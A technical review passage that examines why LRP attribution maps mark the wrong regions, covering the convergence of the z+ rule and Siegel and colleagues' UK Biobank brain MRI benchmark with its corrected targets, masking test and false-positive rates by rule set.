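An input that doesn't affect the output should get zero relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this the "dummy" axiom, one of its axioms for attribution methods. The axiom comes from game theory, where a dummy is a player who adds nothing to any team and so deserves no share of the winnings.

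Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, count LRP among the methods that respect this principle because relevance travels mostly along connections with nonzero weights. That is a good argument for an input with no working connection to the output, but it doesn't cover the ventricle in the example, which has two working connections whose effects cancel. A rule can reflect the cancellation only if it follows both connections and gives each its proper weight.

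A related axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that LRP in general violates it. The known counterexample is a pair of networks that differ only in how they arrange their ReLU operations. The two-input network is also a counterexample for z+. For non-negative inputs, it computes the same function as a simpler network that copies t and ignores v, but z+ would give v no relevance in the simpler network and most of the relevance in the two-input network. LRP-0 gives the same map for both, because input × gradient depends only on the function.

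### Why depth adds to the problem

The example has one subtraction, but in a deep network z+ discards negative contributions at every layer that uses it. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved a general result about the effect of doing this.

Each step of the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i in the layer below. Under the z+ rule, no entry is negative. The complete backward pass multiplies the relevance at the output by the product of all these matrices.

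In a toy example of such products, every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 25 percent to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 75 to 25 after one layer, 62.5 to 37.5 after two, and 51.6 to 48.4 after five. If it starts on the right, the percentages are reversed. After five layers, the two results are so similar that one can barely tell where the relevance started.

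Signed fractions can preserve information about where the relevance started. If each neuron passes 150 percent of its relevance straight down and −50 percent to its neighbour, the total is still 100 percent. After five layers, one unit that starts on the left becomes 16.5 on the left and −15.5 on the right. The starting point is still obvious, but the numbers are much larger. The trade-off between the rules is roughly that z+ maps are less noisy but lose information about where the relevance came from, while LRP-0 maps keep it but are noisy.

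By the theorem, an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. The pattern of relevance at the bottom is then the same whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its strength and sign can vary. This happens because each new column is a combination of the previous columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone they span, and the cone narrows with every layer. The theorem applies only if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal (for non-negative columns, orthogonal means that two neurons pass relevance to entirely separate sets of neurons below).

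The map still varies from scan to scan, because the fractions depend on the activations each scan produces. But the later layers, which turn detected features into a decision or an estimate, lose influence over the map.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that non-negative products converged exponentially fast to a single direction, reaching it to within rounding error after seven steps. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron can pass relevance only to its own neighbourhood. The pattern first converges separately at each location and spreads across the image only as far as the filters overlap. In a ResNet-50 for photographs, however, the last block has a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 filters cover most of it.

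### What the experiments found

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 photographs. In one experiment they made a map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, then compared them using a similarity index where 1 means identical. For the rules that converge, the index was very close to 1. On VGG-16, for example, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. For the other methods, the index was between 0.4 and 0.8.

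They also ran a randomisation check, an older test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, to see whether the map changes. The maps of the converging methods stayed similar even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

Their third experiment kept the weights unchanged but replaced the relevance at some layer with random numbers. It propagated two such random sets down to the input and measured how closely the results aligned. Every method reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input. For z+ on the small network, the median was above 0.999999, so six layers were enough to make the two results point in almost the same direction.

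Some negative relevance in the map is evidently not enough to prevent convergence, because the alpha-beta rule also converged with alpha = 2 and beta = 1. Raising the parameters to 5 and 4 weakened the effect on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and ResNet-50 still showed considerable convergence.

The best evidence that dropping negative contributions causes the convergence comes from DeepLIFT. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other as relevance passes back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues switched off only this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

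Combining rules by layer helped only partly. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below, randomising the weights did change the maps for VGG-16, but mostly by making broad areas stronger or weaker, while the fine detail stayed the same. The combination did not solve the problem for ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer. The ResNet-50 result is less encouraging for brain MRI, because Siegel and colleagues used a three-dimensional ResNet-50 with similar rule combinations.

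### Replies from LRP's developers

Several of LRP's developers criticised the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues asked why LRP does badly on this check but well on occlusion tests, which apply the idea of pixel-flipping to whole regions. In their occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 photographs, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image.

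They attribute the gap to two faults in the check. The first is that noise scores well. The similarity index is lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks somewhat resemble noise, which improves their scores.

The other fault is that randomising the upper layers changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on it whatever the upper weights are, so a good map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If two groups of neurons are equally large and one has activations at least ten times those of the other, the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more, according to a formula by Binder and colleagues. Skip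 connections preserve even more of the network. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed because most of the relevance had bypassed that layer.

They conclude that the check can establish whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that do respond. This seems right, and it weakens one of Sixt and colleagues' three experiments. It weakens the other two much less, because neither asking for a different class nor feeding in random relevance involves random weights. The theorem doesn't rely on a similarity index either.

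The occlusion results are also weaker evidence for z+ than they first appear. One LRP rule in those tests sets β for each neuron so that negative and positive relevance have the same ratio as negative and positive contributions, with β limited to 3. Below that limit, and without a bias, this rule is LRP-0. In the two-input network it gives the right answer when v is 3. When v is 9, the limit takes effect and v gets 60 percent. At least some of LRP's good performance may therefore come from a rule that keeps negative contributions almost in full.

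In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) interpret LRP's insensitivity to the weights more favourably. They prove limits on how large relevance can become. Under z+, if one unit of relevance starts at the output, the values stay between 0 and 1 at every layer, however large the weights are. With α = 2 and β = 1, the permitted range grows fourfold per layer but still does not depend on the weights. The corresponding limit for a gradient is a product of the weight sizes of all layers. They think LRP's weight-independent limits explain why its maps react so little to randomisation, and they compare these limits to gradient clipping, a common way of keeping training stable.

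The practical benefit is that averaged maps converge quickly. One test compared pairs of averages, each taken over maps from 25 to 100 altered copies of a photograph. On ResNet-50, the difference between two averages was hundreds of times smaller for z+ than for the gradient. Much of this gap came from the scale of the maps. After all maps were rescaled to the same overall magnitude, the advantage of z+ shrank to a factor of two or three, and the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1 was about level with the gradient.

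None of this contradicts the convergence argument. A limit on the size of relevance values does not determine which inputs receive them. For example, the incorrect values in the two-input network, 0.25 and 0.75, are both between 0 and 1. Binder and colleagues decline to say which method is best overall.

Too much negative relevance, though, can make maps less faithful to the network. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports this effect in tests on 1,000 photographs when β was too high or γ too low. Both settings let in more negative relevance, along with the noise that z+ was meant to remove.

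*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a third interpretation, in which maps of this family represent the input information that enters the decision and do not score the inputs. One could defend the relevance on v this way, because the network does process v before cancelling it. But the map would still mislead a researcher who wants to know which brain regions an estimate depends on.

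### Why regression may suffer more than object recognition

In a photograph of a dog, the ears, snout and fur all raise the score for "dog", so a map that drops the evidence against "dog" still covers the animal. Even a map that ignored the later layers and showed only strong low-level features would often highlight the dog, since the animal tends to be the most striking thing in the picture. Sixt and colleagues say the fault went unnoticed for so long partly because the usual test photographs contain objects of only one class, so nobody sees that the map for another class would look the same.

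Estimating a quantity is more a matter of weighing positive contributions against negative ones. Suppose some features of a scan suggest a large hippocampus but also respond to head size or nearby fluid. The network can correct for this by subtracting other features, as the two-input network does. The correction reaches the output as negative contributions, and a rule that drops them attributes the estimate to the uncorrected features alone.

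The z+ rule can also give relevance the wrong sign. In Siegel and colleagues' networks, zero stands for the average person, so many people have negative outputs. Suppose an output of −1 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −4. When z+ is applied at the output neuron, it assigns the whole −1 to the feature that pushed the output toward a larger structure and nothing to the feature that pushed it toward a smaller one.

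An epsilon rule in the last layer prevents this reversal, but the layers below it can still converge. If they do, relevance from features that raised the estimate and from features that lowered it spreads over the scan in the same pattern, with opposite signs. The map then cannot show that evidence for a larger structure and evidence for a smaller one came from different places.

Sixt and colleagues thought that dropping negative contributions might be fairly harmless when classifying Alzheimer's disease from MRI. They argued that simple local features are enough to predict the disease, and that there is little conflicting evidence to discard because the disease affects the whole brain. But even if simple local features make a network accurate, its relevance map can still mark the wrong places. The point about conflicting evidence clearly does not extend to regression, where such evidence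 is normal.

All the experiments described here used photographs and classifiers, so the argument about regression is based on the arithmetic. Siegel and colleagues found that LRP located the right region well in photographs but poorly in brain scans, and they attribute this to differences between the two kinds of image. However, most of their brain tasks were regressions and their photograph task was a classification, so the type of task may explain some of the gap.

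## Building a brain MRI task whose answer lies in one known region

We can easily see that v has no effect on the output of the two-input network, but nobody can see which inputs have no effect in a trained MRI network. Counting LRP's false positives therefore requires a prediction task in which one known region holds the information about the target. Predicting a real disease doesn't meet this requirement, so Siegel and colleagues built ten tasks that do, using about 45,000 UK Biobank scans. They left the scans unaltered and changed the quantity the network had to predict, whereas several earlier tests inserted artificial lesions into the images.

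### Why a raw measurement will not do

The UK Biobank supplies several hundred measurements with each scan, called imaging-derived phenotypes, which software computes from the images. Siegel and colleagues chose ten. Two are the average brightness of the putamen and of the pallidum, a small cluster of grey matter next to it. Four are the volumes of the hippocampus, the caudate, the brain stem and a lateral ventricle. The rest are the thickness of two folds of the cortex and the surface area of two others. Every measurement except the brain stem's covers only one side of the brain.

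A network can learn to estimate the volume of the left hippocampus with an R² of 0.83, where 1 means perfect estimates and 0 means estimates no better than giving everyone the average. But some of that accuracy may come from proxies such as head size or the ventricles. If so, a map that highlights them would be correct, and it would be a mistake to count all relevance outside the left hippocampus as error.

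The other raw measurements have the same problem. For nine of the ten, only 6 to 16 percent of the voxels that correlated significantly with the measurement were in or near the measured structure. The share was 42 percent for the lateral ventricle.

### Removing what the rest of the brain can explain

Siegel and colleagues therefore subtracted from each measurement the part that other brain measurements can predict. The procedure has five steps:

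1. Collect measurements of many other regions. For a target deep in the brain they used a set of 99 subcortical measurements, and for a target in the cortex a set of 444 cortical ones.
2. Leave out every measurement of the target structure. For the left hippocampus, this removes the volume and brightness of the hippocampus on both sides.
3. Put the remaining measurements on a common scale and extract their principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of the measurements. The first captures as much of the variation between people as a single sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The early components reflect things that affect the whole brain, such as its size.
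4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the raw target y from the first K components: y = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b_K c_K + r.
5. Discard the prediction and keep the residual r. This is the corrected phenotype (cIDP), which the network then learns to predict from the scan.

Suppose two people both have a left hippocampus of 4.0 cubic centimetres. The first has a large brain, for which the regression predicts 4.4, and the second has a small brain, for which it predicts 3.7. Their corrected values are −0.4 and +0.3. The target is now the size of the hippocampus relative to the size expected from the rest of the brain, which is a more abstract quantity than its volume.

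The residual has zero correlation with each of the K components across the people used to fit the regression. Nonlinear relationships can remain after the correction, and so can anything that only later components capture.

Step 2 leaves the right hippocampus out of the regression because the two hippocampi resemble each other, and including the right one would subtract much of the left one's own variation. The correction may therefore also miss variation that only the two hippocampi share, in which case the right hippocampus could still serve as a proxy for the left.

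The networks could still learn the corrected targets, though they learned some much better than others. R² was 0.88 for caudate volume but only 0.27 for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold in the cortex on the side of the brain. Siegel and colleagues attribute the lower values in the cortex to noisier measurements.

### Choosing the number of components by eye

The number of components, K, determines how much the correction removes. Siegel and colleagues increased K from zero in steps of five. At each step, they mapped the voxels whose brightness correlated with the residual across 5,000 people, and they chose the K whose map looked best confined to the target. In their pallidum example, correlations appeared all over the brain with no components removed, were partly confined with 3, and were limited to the pallidum with 15.

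They acknowledge that this is subjective. Removing too few components leaves proxies elsewhere in the brain, and the test would then penalise a map for correctly showing that the network uses them. Removing too many also removes some of the target's own signal and makes the task harder. But the criterion didn't involve any attribution method, so it has no obvious bias towards any one method.

This choice of K weakens the correlation maps as evidence that the correction worked. After correction, at least 90 percent of the significantly correlated voxels lay inside the target's mask for seven of the ten targets, which is expected because K was picked to make the maps look this way. The share was only 52 and 60 percent for the two thickness targets and 45 percent for the brain stem. With 5,000 scans, though, even a very weak correlation can be significant, so the voxels outside the mask may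 carry little information about the target.

The reported values of K are in doubt. A set of 99 measurements cannot have more than 99 principal components, but the results table lists 175 for the pallidum, 145 for the hippocampus, 125 for the caudate and 120 for the putamen. The text gives 20 to 75 for the two brightness targets and 15 to 55 for the volumes. The cortical counts are at least possible. For the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe, the table lists 425 components, close to the maximum possible after the target's own measurements are removed from the set of 444. With that many components, the residual is almost exactly the part of the target that no weighted sum of the other cortical measurements can predict.

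Siegel and colleagues posted the manuscript on 4 August 2025, and no corrected or journal version seems to have appeared since. One figure still has a note that all its numbers are placeholders, and the code availability statement has a blank where the link should be, so outsiders cannot determine which component counts are right. A follow-up project at the University of Tübingen, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, may resolve this. It runs from 2026 to 2028. Its planned outputs are benchmarks and open tools based on the same kind of localised target.

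### The masking test

The best evidence for the corrected targets comes from a test that was not used to choose K. Siegel and colleagues set all voxels in the target region and a margin around it to zero, trained new networks on the masked scans, and measured R² on test scans masked the same way.

Retraining the network on masked scans makes this a demanding test because it gives the network the chance to learn from clues outside the masked region. Without retraining, the network might fail on a masked scan only because its training data included no brains with a hole in them.

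| Target | R², raw measurement | R², corrected | R², corrected, region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
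| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

For nine targets, the masked networks did little or no better than guessing the average. The hippocampus result also suggests that the gap left by step 2 is small. When the mask covered only the left side, leaving the right hippocampus in the input, the network reached an R² of just 0.04, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between its estimates and the true values.

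The rest of the brain still predicts the brain stem's corrected volume fairly well, with an R² of 0.31, so relevance outside the brain stem could reflect a proxy. The table shows that the brain stem also received the lightest correction, with 15 components. In the main text, Siegel and colleagues write that performance collapses to about zero, without mentioning this case. In the supplement, they call the brain stem and the ventricles minor exceptions, although the table shows no remaining predictability for the ventricle. They exclude both structures when they compare false positives across versions of LRP, so that comparison covers only the other eight targets, which had little or no remaining predictability.

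The manuscript gives the width of the masked margin as 20 millimetres in the methods and 2 millimetres in the appendix. If the hippocampus were a ball of 4 cubic centimetres, a 2-millimetre margin would enlarge the masked region to 7 cubic centimetres and a 20-millimetre margin to about 111. The test would show that even the tissue right beside the hippocampus does not predict the target if the margin was narrow, but would show this only for tissue more than 2 centimetres away if it was wide.

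The description of the masking test also specifies a ResNet with 18 layers, whereas the networks that Siegel and colleagues explained with LRP had 50. A larger network might detect patterns that a smaller one misses, but this seems unlikely to raise R² from 0.00 to a useful level.

### What the test leaves open

The masking test shows that the rest of the brain cannot predict the target on its own, but combining it with the target region may still improve the prediction.

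In the earlier scanner offset example, the best network takes the measured brightness of the putamen and subtracts the brightness of a second patch, which shows only the offset. If we mask the putamen, R² falls to zero, because the offset alone carries no information about the true brightness. The masking test therefore misses the second patch, a suppressor, even though the unmasked network's output depends on both patches.

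This is a realistic possibility here because the correction makes the answer depend on the rest of the brain. The two people with hippocampi of 4.0 cubic centimetres have different corrected values only because the rest of their brains differ, so a network that tells them apart must make some use of that difference. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in the supplement, but in the main text they write that performance depends solely on the target region and that any relevance outside it can be attributed to the explanation method.

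The masking test shows whether a region carries information about the target (the first column in the earlier table of reasons for unexpected relevance), but not whether the output depends on that region (the second column). Relevance far from the target therefore counts as a false positive under the definition used here, but the test can't establish whether it is a method error. Establishing that would require changing the rest of the brain in scans given to the original, unmasked network.

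A feature can be readable from a network's internal activations even when the network does not use it. This is the reverse of a suppressor, a feature that predicts nothing alone but that a network can still use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, a paper by some of the same researchers, examined a skin-cancer classifier for reliance on a microscope-lens artifact. The artifact was in none of the training pictures, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They used a linear probe, a simple model that tries to read a feature from a network's activations. As the artifact coincided more often with melanoma in the pictures used for the check, the probe assigned it up to 12 percent of the total importance.

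### Three harder tasks

The corrected targets are the first of four stages. The other three are closer to clinical research, but their ground truth becomes less certain.

In the second stage, Siegel and colleagues combined corrected targets into two "artificial diseases". A person has the first disease if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus is above the 60th percentile and the corrected volume of the caudate is at or below the 40th. The second disease combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. They excluded everyone who fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure. The ground truth for each disease is both of its regions.

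If the two corrected measures were independent, 64 percent of people would remain after the exclusions, and a quarter of those would be patients. For the first disease, the actual figures were 64 percent and 25.3 percent (7,407 of 29,246 people), which suggests that the correction removed most of what the two regions shared. The networks classified 83 and 80 percent of people correctly. Labeling everyone healthy would be correct for about 75 percent, so the networks only partly learned the diseases.

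In the third stage, a network estimated the volume of real white matter lesions near the ventricles from FLAIR scans and reached an R² of 0.93. The ground truth differs from person to person and comes from lesion outlines drawn automatically by the program BIANCA. However, the lesion volumes were not corrected for confounders. People with many lesions also tend to be older and have wider ventricles, so the network may use these traits as proxies, although the high R² suggests that it mostly measures the lesions.

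In the fourth stage, a network estimated age after training on 27,513 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. No region is the right answer for age, so Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 brain regions by relevance and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that a 2011 meta-analysis by Walhovd and colleagues linked to ageing. They call this a plausibility check, not ground truth. The check is particularly weak for LRP because the list includes the brain stem and four parts of the ventricular system. A method that highlighted these structures in every scan, whatever the network did, would have them counted as matches.

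### How the maps are scored

Before scoring a brain map, Siegel and colleagues took the absolute value of the relevance at every voxel, so that evidence for a larger structure and evidence for a smaller one counted equally. They blurred the map slightly, divided it by its 99th percentile and set everything below that percentile to zero. They tried lower cutoffs, but the 99th percentile gave the best scores for nearly every method and task.

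The main score is relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of total absolute relevance that lies inside the ground-truth mask M:

RMA = Σ_{v in M} |R_v| / Σ_{all v} |R_v|

The measure comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which tested attribution methods on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. A network answered questions about the pictures, such as what a certain sphere was made of. The shapes stood on a plain grey surface that held no information, so any relevance assigned to it was clearly misplaced.

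For the corrected targets, Siegel and colleagues fitted the mask to each person's anatomy and extended it by 2 millimetres, because the edge of a structure contains information about its size. If the masking test used the 20-millimetre margin, nobody has shown that the tissue between 2 and 20 millimetres is uninformative, so RMA may unfairly penalise relevance there.

RMA also depends on the size of the target. If relevance were spread evenly over a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, a 7-cubic-centimetre hippocampus mask would contain 0.6 percent of it. An RMA of 0.3 for the hippocampus is therefore about 50 times what an even spread would give, but the same RMA would be poor for a shape that fills a third of a picture.

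The second score is the hit rate, which Siegel and colleagues call the true positive rate. They rank brain regions by the 99th percentile of the map's values inside each one. The hit rate is the percentage of cases in which the target region ranks in the top three. They allow three places because the grooves next to a fold of cortex often rank high and may help to define its border. A map can rank the target region in the top three and still have most of its relevance in the wrong places.

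The false positive rate (FPR) is meant to measure relevance in those wrong places. Siegel and colleagues extend the target mask by 2 centimetres and use the 99th percentile of the map's values within the enlarged region as a threshold. Any relevance outside the region that exceeds this threshold counts as a false positive. The wide margin makes the measure cautious. The margin is justified whichever one the masking test used, because tissue more than 2 centimetres from the target predicted nothing in either case.

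However, the threshold varies from map to map, as three invented maps show. The values are relevance levels, and each level occurs in enough voxels to affect the 99th percentile.

| Map | In the target | Elsewhere within 2 cm | Beyond 2 cm | False positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | No |
| B | 5 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 10 | 6 | No |

Maps A and B have the same relevance far from the target, but only B counts as a false positive because its relevance in the target is lower. Map C is worse than B because it also has strong relevance near the target but outside it. That nearby relevance raises the threshold, so the misplaced relevance farther away is not counted. Something like this could happen with the caudate, which borders a ventricle. The postcentral gyrus, near the top of the head, has no ventricle within 2 centimetres. Comparing the FPR of two methods on the same target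 is therefore safer than comparing FPRs between two targets.

Very compact maps can also be at a disadvantage. The strongest 1 percent of voxels in an enlarged region of 111 cubic centimetres fill about 1.1 cubic centimetres. If a map concentrates its relevance in a smaller volume than that, the threshold drops to the level of the surroundings, and faint relevance elsewhere can exceed it.

Siegel and colleagues do not make entirely clear what the FPR is a percentage of. The main text refers to the percentage of cases, while the supplement defines a false positive by the intensity at individual points. The FPR is most naturally read as the percentage of people whose map contains at least one false positive, which would count a small spot just above the cutoff as much as a brain stem that is bright from end to end. It can hardly be the percentage of all distant voxels, because the cutoff sets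 about 99 percent of the map to zero and many reported rates are far above 1 percent.

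## How often LRP marks the wrong region, and which propagation rules do so

Siegel and colleagues found false positives with all four LRP rule sets they tested. The average false positive rate (FPR) over eight corrected targets ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 across the rule sets, compared with 0.04 for SmoothGrad on the same networks. The FPR is most likely a share of people, in which case a rate of 0.5 means half of the maps had at least one false spot more than 2 centimetres from the target.

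| Target | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonPlusFlat | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
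| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

LRP did worst on the thickness of the short insular gyrus, with false positive rates from 0.86 to 0.99. A map of random noise would score about the same, because roughly 1 percent of the distant voxels would exceed the threshold by chance, and a single one makes the map count as a false positive. SmoothGrad had a rate of only 0.04 on the same network, which suggests that LRP's high rates don't come from the network relying on distant regions, even though it was the least accurate of the ten (R² = 0.27).

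For the volume of the hippocampus, a structure important in Alzheimer's research, LRP marked a distant region in 41% to 72% of people, depending on the rule set. SmoothGrad's rate rounds to 0%, or at most 22 of the 4,576 people in the test set.

LRP did best on the area of the gyrus rectus, where its false-positive rates were between 0.08 and 0.22, compared with 0.02 for SmoothGrad. The network for this target was less accurate than the one for the hippocampus (R² of 0.41 compared with 0.72), so poor accuracy doesn't explain why some targets have more false positives.

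All four rule sets had their highest FPRs on the same four targets, in the same order: the short insular gyrus, the postcentral gyrus, the hippocampus and the caudate. The gyrus rectus always had the lowest. The target evidently affects the FPR more than the choice among these rule sets does, although some of the variation between targets may come from the FPR's threshold, which depends on what lies near each structure.

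Siegel and colleagues also tested the difference in relevance mass accuracy (RMA) between SmoothGrad and each LRP rule set, and got p-values below 0.00001. These p-values are not very informative, because the standard errors reflect variation between participants, and with thousands of participants even a small difference would be significant. The table is more convincing, because SmoothGrad has the lowest rate in every row.

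Grad-CAM, the most common method in the field, also marks the wrong regions. Its usual version placed the target among the top three regions in 0 percent of cases for the putamen and the short insular gyrus, and in 6 percent for the hippocampus. SmoothGrad did so in 99 or 100 percent of cases for each of the eight targets.

### Where the false relevance lies

The misplaced relevance forms broad patterns that extend far beyond the target, often on both sides of the brain. Siegel and colleagues show this for the brightness of the putamen and for the two thickness targets. All eight targets are on one side only, so the matching structure on the other side should receive no relevance. They single out the ventricles and the brain stem as prone to false relevance.

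The same patterns appear in individual maps and in the average over all test participants. Random errors would even out in an average, so these errors must recur in roughly the same places from person to person. Averaging LRP maps over a group of patients will therefore not remove them, and a researcher may mistake them for a reliable finding about a network of brain regions.

*Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* applied LRP and SmoothGrad to MRI scans and also reports strong signals in the brain stem, where shrinkage is not characteristic of early Alzheimer's disease. For one pathology, deposits of the protein tau, the two methods agreed on the temporal lobes, where a signal is expected. The brain stem signals closely resemble the artefacts in the UK Biobank test, but the dementia study had no ground truth and used more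 than one method, so it can't show that LRP caused them.

### Changing only the first layer

EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat differ only in the first layer, as do EpsilonPlus and EpsilonPlusFlat. The table from Siegel and colleagues can therefore serve as a partial experiment on the first layer, although they did not design it as one.

Using the flat rule in the first layer lowered the FPR for every target, whether the middle layers used alpha-beta or z+. The average fell by about a third with alpha-beta, from 0.54 to 0.36, and by about a quarter with z+, from 0.56 to 0.42. Some of the error seems to depend on the first-layer rule, but much of it remains when that rule changes. This is an inference from the table, not a conclusion Siegel and colleagues draw.

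A plausible reason for the improvement is that the flat rule ignores voxel values, while z+ can give dark voxels a large share of the relevance because their values are negative after normalisation. Suppose a first-layer filter covers a dark voxel with the value −0.5 and a tissue voxel with the value 1.2, with weights of −1 and 0.5. Under z+, the contributions are 0.5 and 0.6, so the dark voxel gets 45 percent of the relevance. The flat rule gives every voxel under the filter the same small share.

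The flat rule also smooths the map, and smoothing alone could lower the FPR. The first filters of a ResNet are typically seven voxels wide, which is 7 millimetres here, so the flat rule blurs the map more than the 4-millimetre blur applied to all maps before scoring. As interpreted here, the FPR compares the highest value far from the target with the 99th percentile near it. Blurring usually reduces an isolated peak more than a percentile, so it can improve a map's score without changing where the relevance lies overall. Blurring the EpsilonPlus maps by the same amount and scoring them again would check this, but Siegel and colleagues report no such test.

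The false positive rate may understate the improvement from the flat rule. If a map has ten false spots and the rule removes nine, the map still counts as a false positive. This could be why the rate for the short insular gyrus hardly changed.

When both use the flat rule in the first layer, alpha-beta and z+ differ only in the middle layers. The z+ version has a higher false-positive rate for seven of the eight targets, but the averages are fairly close, at 0.42 for z+ and 0.36 for alpha-beta. A small advantage for alpha-beta would be expected if dropping negative contributions causes part of the problem, because alpha-beta keeps them but weights them incorrectly.

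### Input × gradient and the middle layers

Siegel and colleagues also tested input × gradient, which in a ReLU network is equivalent to LRP-0 in every layer. They describe its performance as strong and count it among the reliable methods, though the FPR table omits it. If the most basic version of LRP works on these networks, propagating relevance backward through the layers can't by itself explain the false positives.

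They conclude that the findings "do not indicate fundamental flaws in the LRP framework itself" and blame rule sets optimised for photographs. They advise treating LRP's current standard configurations as provisional until there are rule sets for brain MRI. They are harsher in the abstract, where they describe artefacts that suggest an incompatibility with neuroimaging data.

In the last layer, the four rule sets use the epsilon rule, which is almost the same as LRP-0 when ε is small. The first layer accounts for perhaps a quarter to a third of the FPR, going by the comparison above. The rest therefore most likely comes from the middle layers, where the rule sets use z+ or alpha-beta.

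The case would be much stronger with two more rule sets. One would use LRP-0 in the first layer and z+ in the middle, and the other would do the reverse. Without them, it remains possible that the rules in the first and middle layers cause false positives only in combination.

Another possible explanation is a fault in canonisation, the step that merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers. This would corrupt the results from the four rule sets but not those from input × gradient, which is the pattern Siegel and colleagues found. They used the standard procedure in the Zennit library and did not report checking that it worked on their three-dimensional network. But they discussed the implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's developers, which makes a crude mistake less likely.

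Two other results fit the suspicion about the middle layers:

- In the multiple sclerosis comparison, input × gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, while Excitation Backprop, which is z+ in every layer, agreed with the LRP rule set.
- Gibaru and Nyiri asked a photograph classifier to explain a second class. Every rule except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost as it had for the first class, because the choice of class entered those maps only at the output layer. If the same happens in a brain network, the map will mostly show whatever the earlier layers respond to.

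Keeping the negative contributions does not fully prevent misleading maps, however. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, one of the two LRP variants used the epsilon rule and also highlighted uninformative watermarks.

Earlier advice on brain scans was the opposite. Rahman and colleagues find that neuroimaging studies have used many different LRP rules with little justification, and cite one in which z+ gave clinically valuable results for Alzheimer's disease. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review, reports that Pohl and colleagues compared single rules with combinations for Alzheimer's and found that combinations gave more focused maps. As recently as July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeated the general claim that combined rules reflect a model's behaviour better than any single rule.

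These recommendations conflict with the UK Biobank results less than they seem to. Nobody knows in advance which regions a network for Alzheimer's disease relies on, so a focused map may still be wrong.

Siegel and colleagues call for systematic experiments that change one rule or setting at a time. They moved their own analysis of LRP's sensitivity to its settings to a separate manuscript, which had not appeared by early December 2026. The first-layer comparison and the input × gradient result are therefore the best available evidence about which rules fail on brain MRI.

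### How SmoothGrad works

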